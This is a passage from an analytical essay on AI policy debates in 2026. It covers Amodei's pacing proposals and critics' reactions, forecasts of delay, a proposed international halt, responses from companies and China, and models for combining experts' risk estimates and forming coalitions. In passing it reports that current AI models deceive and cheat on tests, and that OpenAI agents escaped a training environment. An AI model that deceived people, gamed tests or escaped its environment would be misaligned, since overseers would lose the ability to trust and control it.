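Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He had also seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

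That is a belief about AI, specifically about how quickly alignment research can succeed, but his refusal to stop comes more from a belief about China. In the same essay, he called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger for the United States and the world" and asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

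Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports a new 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

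Some critics objected less to the plan than to its author. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubted that the industry could police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about the article, Karpf (2026) answered that bank supervisors matter only because governments can impose serious penalties.

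This is a belief about politics, and people could hold it whatever they thought about alignment. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers it by asking for binding rules. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and says a federal law should generally leave states free to go further. Anthropic still has good reason to prefer rules it can easily meet, so Karpf's objection applies to who writes the details.

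### How much time is enough

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the November essay but thought it fell far short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects above all that Amodei claims the right choices can make the risks "very small" while barely mentioning international coordination. The group thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

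In this argument, whether American companies can slow down alone depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe and how far the United States is ahead of China. If safety takes one or two years and the lead is about as long, they can slow down and still finish first. If safety takes ten years, no likely lead is long enough, and the United States would have to reach an agreement with China, let China go ahead, or build the technology before knowing how to control it.

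Amodei and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about China partly because they disagree about alignment. Someone who came to agree with the group that alignment will take many years would have a strong reason to want a deal with China, even if they trusted its government no more than before.

Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would gain. The group's forecasting model tracks two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work. These are the median delays:

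| Measure | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect because it can delay the use of each new generation of models to build the next. But the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress, and the estimate for the longer one also assumes that they apply it to every small improvement in a model. All of the estimates are very uncertain.

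The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then seek an international slowdown under either Plan A, the group's own design, or Plan S, a halt proposed by researchers at MIRI. If China was determined to race whatever the United States offered, the group would turn to Plan B, which means resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

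In August the group had published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes four ways the United States could start alone. The first is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The second would require companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish in full, leaving at most 5% for private work on better models. Another option would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

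The fourth option is a legal limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle, and give the example of a 1% limit on existential risk per month. Even that limit is loose, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). They also warn that judgments about risk are subjective, which leaves the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Counting the chips a company devotes to each task is much easier than agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

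If the United States slowed down alone, it would not necessarily lose its lead to China. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies learn partly from American models, by stealing their designs or training on their answers (distillation), so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. Both points suggest that the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead, but neither makes its lead long enough for a slowdown of many years.

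### The case for an international halt

MIRI's researchers would pause development before trying to build superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications, and development could resume when it no longer carried catastrophic risks.

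Verification is central to the agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Limits on the size of training runs help because a very large run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Research is harder to police because a better training method could fit in a notebook, and might let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips than the limit allows.

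*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in 2023, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. But they offer their design as a direction for research and policy, so the feasibility objection is weaker against it than against a plan for immediate adoption.

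Whether a halt is desirable depends mostly on how dangerous AI is. If today's methods will almost certainly produce a superintelligence that kills everyone, as MIRI believes, no country gains anything by building it first. If careful developers can make the risk very small, a halt would delay medical and economic progress by years for little gain. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not get there first applies better to a unilateral halt than to a halt by treaty, which would stop China too. The argument still applies to a treaty if China could cheat undetected.

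### The companies take sides

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed pacing AI development but not stopping it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He accepted that monitoring and safety cases (detailed arguments that a system is safe) have significant downsides, but thought they were worth it. OpenAI also agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, supported international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop", a position that leaves more room for a halt than Amodei's.

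Altman's position, like Amodei's, follows mainly from the belief that AI is dangerous enough to justify expensive precautions but controllable enough to keep building. Altman also said that American competitive pressure should not excuse recklessness. He evidently gives some weight to the race with China, but not enough to override safety.

Others supported the aim but disagreed about who should be in charge. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models, because rivals understand the technology better than officials and have a reason to find faults. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a "handful of entities" to control it. These views are mostly about politics and whom to trust with veto power.

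Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed any coordinated slowdown. His main reason was that people won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask, so companies already have a strong incentive to align them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He noted that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need, similarly said that companies should fix an unsafe product but otherwise "run as fast as they can".

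This position assumes that dangerous AI will be a bad product and that customers will reject it. Customers can punish an agent that books the wrong flight, but they are less able to punish one that serves them well and harms strangers, and they may never hear about a model that misbehaves before release. The OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei had escaped from a training environment, so customers could not have avoided them by choosing a competitor's product.

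Zuckerberg also relied on legal liability. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), Meta had agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about its platforms' potential harm to children. The prospect of paying that much gives companies a reason to be careful, but the settlement came after the alleged harm, and courts could not award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

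Coordination carries its own legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, reports an antitrust suit against four of the companies over the pacing effort. This legal risk is one reason Amodei wanted government support for the second step of his plan. A law requiring every company to slow down would also remove much of the advantage a company gains by ignoring the others' agreement.

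President Donald Trump's first answer was about China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that could find Amodei's fears about AI reasonable and still refuse to slow down. But the administration did not reject the whole plan. Amodei noted that by November the White House had published an accord recommending steps similar to embedded evaluators and had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

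### The reaction in China

Chinese officials and state media focused on the parts of Amodei's September essay about China. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the objections of three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei admitted that pacing would need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

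These objections rest on beliefs about American motives, so a person could hold them and still agree with Amodei about AI. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), Chinese experts argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who don't both want to contain China.

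Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could answer that the restrictions preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down without being overtaken, and that they give China a reason to negotiate. But the restrictions also give China grounds to suspect that any slowdown is a trick.

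The AI Futures Project's plan deals with this partly through timing. The United States would first pause and make China an offer, then apply pressure only if talks failed, whereas Amodei would restrict chips and seek cooperation at the same time. Chinese leaders are more likely to see the offer as sincere if the pause comes first, but this approach is also riskier if China uses the pause to catch up. The choice therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders would do, which few AI researchers have any special ability to predict.

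### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the safety community is splitting into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race towards it. Members of both camps signed a 2023 statement about extinction risk. In 2025, Tegmark offered the heads of the leading American AI companies a statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, but none signed.

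Tegmark thinks the public should know about the difference between Camp A and Camp B, because people often assume that everyone is simply for or against AI. He also says Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding safety standards like those for medicines.

Several readers accepted that the disagreement was real but objected to asking people which side they were on. Once people see a view as part of their identity, they tend to defend it instead of thinking about it. One reader cited climate change in the United States, where public doubt grew as the evidence accumulated because the subject had become a test of political loyalty. Another doubted the comparison because climate policy has advanced in many countries and polarisation is only one of the obstacles to it.

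Others said the division left them out. One wanted to try hard for global coordination while also preparing for its failure, and thought a fairly responsible company shouldn't stop alone. An OpenAI employee had a different reason for refusing to sign. They thought a vague prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop AI in secret. Someone can expect people to respond to a ban this way and still be very worried about superintelligence.

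Tegmark's defenders replied that unity can also be dangerous. They argued that if one group thinks building superintelligence will kill everyone and the other is building it, treating the two as allies hides the most important fact about them. One defender wrote that the post helped to dissolve a "conflationary alliance", meaning an alliance held together by a word that its members understand differently. The critics' best answer was that people can argue against racing without assigning each other to camps. One critic noted that proponents of caution are a minority, so they have more to gain from a discussion than from a fight.

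Tegmark's division only partly fits the positions people took in 2026. It correctly separates Amodei, who would keep building, from MIRI, which would stop. But Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block dangerous models, which is close to what Tegmark expects of Camp B. Zuckerberg, by contrast, wants each company to decide for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), on the other side of the division, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but strongly agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

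## How people with different fears reach the same priority

To decide how much attention AI deserves, a person needs to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, but often not which kind it would be. Experts who fear different catastrophes can therefore give the danger the same priority. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, reasoned this way when she told Scientific American that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Whether the concerns add together depends on how the dangers are related and whether the same precautions would reduce several of them.

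### Four experts and three pathways

Suppose four experts estimate the chance of three kinds of catastrophe over the next ten years. Expert A mainly fears a takeover by misaligned AI, B fears misuse, C fears power concentration, and D doubts all three.

| Expert | Takeover | Misuse | Power concentration | Total if only one can happen | Total if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 9.8% |
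| B | 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% | 9.8% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 8% | 10% | 9.8% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If at most one of the catastrophes can happen, each expert's total risk is the sum of the three figures. If they are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the odds of another, the sum counts futures with two catastrophes twice. A's estimate of the chance of avoiding all three is then 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 90.2%, which leaves a risk of 9.8%.

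On each pathway, one of the three worried experts gives an estimate eight times as high as each of the other two, but all three have the same total of 10%. Averaging their estimates gives 3.3% for each pathway, so no pathway stands out, even though each of the three sees a large danger and has a definite view of where it lies. The average total is still 10%, and including D lowers it only to 7.6%. The top concerns listed by Saeri and colleagues' panel could be scattered for the same reason.

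### What an average can hide

The ordinary average keeps the total at 10% because it calculates the group's probability for an event only from the members' probabilities for that event. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) doubt that this makes sense for an event that combines unrelated parts, such as "snow or wind". To estimate the chance of snow or wind, a group should arguably use its members' views on snow and their views on wind. "AI catastrophe" also combines unrelated parts.

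Geometric pooling, one of the alternatives, does take the parts into account. It multiplies the experts' figures for each outcome, takes the root (the cube root, for three experts) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a takeover, the cube root of 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01 is 2%, and the other two pathways give the same. "No catastrophe" stays at 90%, so the figures add up to 96%, and rescaling raises each pathway to 2.1%. The group's total is then 6.25%, although A, B and C all said 10%. Using the majority's figure for each pathway would lower the total further, to 3%, because two of the three experts put each pathway at 1%.

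The right way to combine experts' estimates depends on how much information they share. Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. If the experts have separate evidence, the group may know more than any member, and its estimate can fall outside the range of theirs. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each has some evidence for it and none against, their combined confidence is 32%. If each treats the remaining 85% or 80% as evidence against it, the combined figure is about 4%. AI experts share some information, since they read many of the same papers, but a virologist and a machine learning engineer also know different things.

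People can agree on an estimate that their combined evidence would show to be wrong. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each secretly draw a ball and put it back, then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will assume the other drew a black one and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", an observer should conclude that both drew white, so the number is even. Similarly, A and B might both abandon their 10% estimate if they shared their evidence, A's about training and B's about viruses.

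Mongin also argues that agreement carries no weight when people's reasons conflict. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, while the rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it unchanged. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls this kind of consensus superficial because people differ in both tastes and beliefs, and the two differences cancel out.

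The agreement among A, B and C is sounder than the agreement about the bridge, because they differ only in their beliefs. Some of the people who wanted the bridge will regret it whatever effect it has, but if AI took over, B and C would think it as terrible as A would. Their agreement is still weaker than their three matching totals make it look, because each expert thinks the other two are badly wrong about their main fear.

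### When the sceptic would pay

An expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. Suppose each catastrophe would kill everyone, and a set of precautions would cut every risk by a tenth. The total risk would fall by one percentage point for A, B and C, which is worth $100,000 per person, and by 0.03 points for D, which is worth $3,000. All four experts should support the precautions if they cost $2,000 per person, but D should oppose them if they cost $10,000.

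Jones also calculates how much a country should spend when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The main version of the model assumes that half the risk is avoidable, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, and that the danger arrives in ten years. A 1% risk then justifies spending 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives. A 0.5% risk justifies 8.3%, and a 0.1% risk justifies nothing.

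Putting D's total risk of 0.3% into Jones's formula gives spending of about 2.7% of GDP on precautions that reduce all three risks. D would spend nothing on precautions against only one of them. Adding up the risks therefore matters more to D than to A, who would act on the risk of a takeover alone. D's support is also fragile, because D would spend nothing if each pathway needed separate precautions, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 42% of the avoidable risk.

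For comparison, Jones puts the death rate from Covid-19 at around 0.3% and estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, though perhaps not wisely. Some real sceptics give lower figures than D. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median of 0.12%, which is too low to justify any spending in the main version of Jones's model. But they put the risk of a broader set of disasters by 2100 at 7.6%, and could consider precautions worthwhile because of it.

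### Shared causes and time to learn

Experts can also agree on a priority because their pathways have early causes in common. The more causes the pathways share, the less the choice of priority depends on which expert is right about the most likely outcome. Suppose hurried testing contributes to all three pathways, and slower testing would cut each risk by a quarter. A's, B's and C's totals would all fall from 10% to 7.5%. By contrast, a filter that halved the risk of misuse would lower B's total to 6%, but A's and C's only to 9.5%.

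Saeri and colleagues give a reason to expect people with different fears to share priorities. One AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce several risks at once. Racing between developers also contributes to several risks, though each developer still has reason not to slow down alone.

People who can't tell which catastrophe is coming may also agree to avoid irreversible decisions, because a choice that leaves other choices open has extra value, called option value. Suppose a country can build a powerful AI now or wait a year. A safe AI is worth 200 units, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, building now has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000, or 80. Waiting reduces the value of a safe AI to 190, but if tests in the meantime reveal whether the AI is dangerous, the country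 can cancel a dangerous one. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 190, or 171. Even if the tests caught only one dangerous AI in ten, waiting would be worth 81, slightly more than building now.

A, B and C would want to test for different things, but all of them would wait. D wouldn't, because at a 0.3% risk, building now is worth 196 and waiting is worth at most 189. Jones cites a related result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

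The benefit of waiting comes entirely from learning something. Without tests, waiting would be worth 71, less than building at once. Waiting could also be worth much less if a careless rival built the same AI during the year.

### Overlapping risks and long lists

Adding up risks can exaggerate the total if they overlap or tend to happen together, which is partly why Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures that way. But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the largest single risk. A's total must therefore lie between 8% and 10%, however the pathways are connected. D's could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.3%, and in Jones's model spending stops when the risk falls to about 0.24%. Overlap therefore hardly affects the worried experts but could reverse the sceptic's decision.

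Long lists of speculative stories are a more serious problem. Someone who gives 20 independent stories a 1% chance each, just because they can't rule them out, ends up with an 18% chance that at least one comes true. This habit might never show up in a record of past forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The essay also suggests that AI researchers may lean towards high figures, since believing that AI will change the world is one reason people enter the field.

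The best safeguard is to estimate the total first and then divide it among the stories, so that adding a story lowers the probability of the others instead of raising the total. Breaking each story into steps also helps. A story that needs five things to happen, each with an even chance given the ones before, has only about a 3% chance of coming true. A could drop both of the 1% figures and still be left with 8%. These checks can't correct a bias that all the experts share.

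### Small probabilities

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a believer gives up in this life. Some critics think the case for AI precautions works the same way, because a large enough loss can seem to justify any expense, however unlikely the loss is. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but get confused at around 1 in a billion. D's total, about 1 in 330, is within the range people can reason about. Jones's main results also count only people who are alive today, so they don't depend on the trillions who might live in the future.

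Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay on unreliable probabilities, have a stronger objection. They think even a 10% estimate shouldn't guide policy if it is only a guess, with no past cases to base it on. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a ban on open models would harm a company, that company could fairly ask for a better reason than a forecaster's guess.

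This is a good argument against any policy that would be right at 10% and wrong at 3%. It is a weaker argument against taking any precautions, because a government that does nothing is also guessing that the risk is low. Jones ran 10 million simulations, setting the risk at random between 0 and 2% and also varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but was zero in a third of the runs. Critics could reject the ranges Jones chose, but a government could look for precautions that are worth their cost at every estimate it considers reasonable. In the earlier example, precautions that cost $2,000 per person would pass this test from D's 0.3% to A's 10%, while precautions that cost $10,000 would not.

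### What the priority is worth

People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about what to give up to reduce it. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that would make people much richer but might kill everyone. Under a standard assumption about how much people value extra income, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If they care less about getting richer once they are comfortable, the limit falls to 2% or less. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore disagree about whether to build it. Even the more cautious person might accept a 25% risk if medical advances from AI would halve death rates.

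People can share a priority without agreeing on how much to sacrifice for it. The priority can still justify precautions that require less sacrifice than the least cautious person would accept, although the choice among them will depend partly on which pathway each person fears. Someone who would accept a 25% risk for medical progress would still rather face 9% than 10%, and so has reason to support any safeguard that requires little sacrifice and doesn't delay the cures.

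## How one measure can win support for different reasons

People who share a priority still have to choose what to do about it, and they may choose the same measure for different reasons. Judges often do this, because they must decide who wins each case even when they disagree about justice.

### Agreement without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized." *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people agree on a result and a fairly modest reason for it, but leave the deeper principle open. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) give the example of a law to protect endangered species. Some supporters think people have duties to nature itself, others fear that ecosystems will become unstable, and others hope that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the law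 without deciding who is right.

Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, a judge who served on the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. The commission based them on past practice instead of a theory of punishment, because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". Breyer suggested that doubters try ranking every crime by how much punishment it deserves, then compare lists with their friends.

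Judges have practical reasons to work this way. They have many cases and little time, and they must keep working with colleagues whose basic commitments they don't share. Sunstein advises them to stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case, and to use a larger theory only if they can't decide it without one.

People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should provide "a margin of safety" and leaving officials to decide how wide it should be. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech helps people write a constitution, while agreement on particular practices helps them live under one. In AI policy, "humans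 must stay in control" is such an abstraction, and a rule that outside auditors must test a model before its release is a particular practice.

The philosopher John Rawls described a related kind of agreement in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987). In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies each have their own moral grounds for supporting the same conception of political justice. A believer might support religious toleration because true faith can't be forced, and a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people should shape their own lives. Rawls was looking for shared principles that could hold a society together for generations, whereas Sunstein starts with people who can't agree on principles but can agree on a case.

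Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty between two rival states. Both states keep the treaty because they know that neither would gain by breaking it, but either may break it if circumstances change. Rawls tells the two apart by asking whether each side would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, since both thought a ruler should suppress false religion. An AI company might also fail it, by supporting common safety standards while its rivals are close behind but dropping them once it was two years ahead.

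### Applying the idea to AI

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, proposed that people worried about present harms and people worried about more distant dangers work together through incompletely theorized agreements. They feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 left people with a lasting, crude picture of the field. Biologists had done better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. These are only two cases, though, and the biologists had the advantage of being able to apply the standards in their own laboratories.

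Stix and Maas recommend this approach when the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and both sides share a practical problem that needs urgent attention. The forecasting project in which sceptics and worried experts argued for two months is good evidence that the first condition holds for AI risk. The second is more controversial, because someone who expects AI to spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could reasonably prefer to keep arguing. Stix and Maas acknowledge that they are assuming urgency and that others might not.

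One example is restraint in publishing AI research that people could misuse. Some researchers would support it because they worry about crime and disinformation today, and others because they fear the open release of far more powerful systems later. Another example is limiting technology that lets authorities steer what people see and believe. People who study surveillance already object to such technology, while people who think about the distant future fear that one generation of rulers could use it to make their values permanent.

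Stix and Maas also admit that such agreements have drawbacks. Because the parties haven't examined their differences, they may not discover the limits of their agreement until it breaks down. Settling early on one policy could also end a discussion that would have produced a better one. And if the parties draft carelessly, they may end up with a sentence such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas consider this the worst of both worlds, since it hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They recommend keeping to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

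Rawls would say the parties also need shared rules for weighing evidence, because he considered agreement on principles worthless without them. Two experts who both want audits may still disagree about whether a model that cheated in one test out of fifty has failed.

### The condition for joining

An agreement can hold only if each member expects it to be better than no agreement, judged by that member's own beliefs. It need not be anyone's favourite measure, and nobody has to accept anyone else's estimates. For a member who thinks only one of the catastrophes can happen, the calculation is:

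Net gain = (probability of each catastrophe × fraction by which the measure cuts it, added up) − cost

The imaginary experts A, B and C each put the catastrophe they fear most at 8% and the other two at 1%. A most fears a takeover, B misuse, and C power concentration. D puts all three at 0.1%. Suppose the expense and delay of each measure are as bad as half a percentage point of extra risk. The table shows how many percentage points each measure would take off each expert's total risk, before subtracting that half point.

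| Measure | Cost | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits (cut every risk by a tenth) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Alignment research (cuts takeover by 40%) | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Bundle of three targeted measures (each cuts a different risk by 40%) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| Central project (cuts takeover by 30%, raises power concentration by half) | 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.02 |

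Outside audits leave A, B and C each half a point better off. A wants the auditors to look for hidden goals, B for skill in virology and C for secret loyalties, but they can all support the same law. They don't have to agree on exactly how well audits work either. Each should join as long as they think audits would cut their total risk by more than a twentieth.

D won't join on these grounds. Even a measure that removed every risk would be worth only 0.3 points to D, less than its cost. To win D over, the others would have to find a measure that costs much less or offer a benefit unrelated to catastrophe, such as protection from fraud.

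Alignment research is worth far more to A than audits are, but B and C would each lose a tenth of a point from it. A could make up for this by also supporting a measure against misuse for B and one against power concentration for C. The bundle gives each of them 4 points and takes away 1.5, and the net gain of 2.5 is five times what they get from audits.

But support for the bundle is less stable. A's net gain from alignment research alone would be 2.7, slightly more than from the whole bundle, because the other two measures give A only 0.8 points for a cost of 1. If alignment research passed first, A would have a reason to stop supporting the other two measures, and B and C would have the same reason if theirs passed first. The three measures therefore have to pass together, or the members have to trust one another. Rawls called this kind of bargain a modus vivendi, whereas each of the three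 members would support audits whatever the others did.

The central project fails for a different reason. It would lower A's total risk by 1.9 points but raise C's by 3.7, so C should oppose it even if it cost nothing. More discussion of A's fears wouldn't help unless it changed C's estimates, but a safeguard might. Suppose the project came with a measure that cut the increased risk of power concentration by 40%, from 12% to 7.2% by C's estimate. C's total risk would then fall by 1.1 points for a cost of 1, just enough to justify support, though C would still prefer the safeguard without the project. B's total risk would fall by only 0.4 points for the same cost, so B should stay out.

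Real experts also disagree about what each measure would do, which the example leaves out. MIRI's researchers, for instance, might doubt that an audit could detect a superintelligence's real goals. They would then gain less from audits than A does, however high they think the risk is.

### A bundle that depends on trust

In 2025, some safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI to develop fast, discussed a deal on American AI policy. Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and accelerationists would get a federal law overriding many of the state AI laws they dislike. Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes the conversations at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI researchers, officials and writers.

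Leicht favoured the deal and met few people at the conference who would have refused it if it had been up to them. The obstacle was distrust. Many of those present had fought each other the year before over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and each camp wondered whether the other would cheat. The distrust grew soon after the conference, when a public call to prohibit superintelligence confirmed some accelerationists' fears about the safety movement, and attacks on Anthropic over another Californian law made safety advocates doubt that accelerationists wanted to compromise.

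The example of A, B and C suggests that this distrust was partly rational. Once Congress had overridden the state laws, the accelerationists would have had less reason to defend strict federal rules, and a later Congress could have weakened those rules. By November 2026, both Amodei and Mowshowitz wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, a freedom that safety advocates would have given up in the deal.

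### Rival forecasters write a joint text

Two teams with opposite forecasts found it easier to agree on measures that each already wanted. One team was Narayanan and Kapoor, and the other had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. In July 2025, people from both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought the group together, drafted a joint text, which the others revised until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

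About half of the text's eleven points are recommendations. Both teams say nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let today's systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also say developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should regularly examine models during and after training. Both want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

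Both sides also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, but for partly different reasons. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI research done by AI could lead to an explosion of new abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow this down. They still want companies to be open about their progress, because they think openness is useful in either case and accept that they might be wrong.

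The teams still disagree mainly about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will be better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They also think other controls can manage much of the risk if alignment falls short, whereas the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Both teams would fund alignment research, but they might disagree about whether a company should wait for it to succeed.

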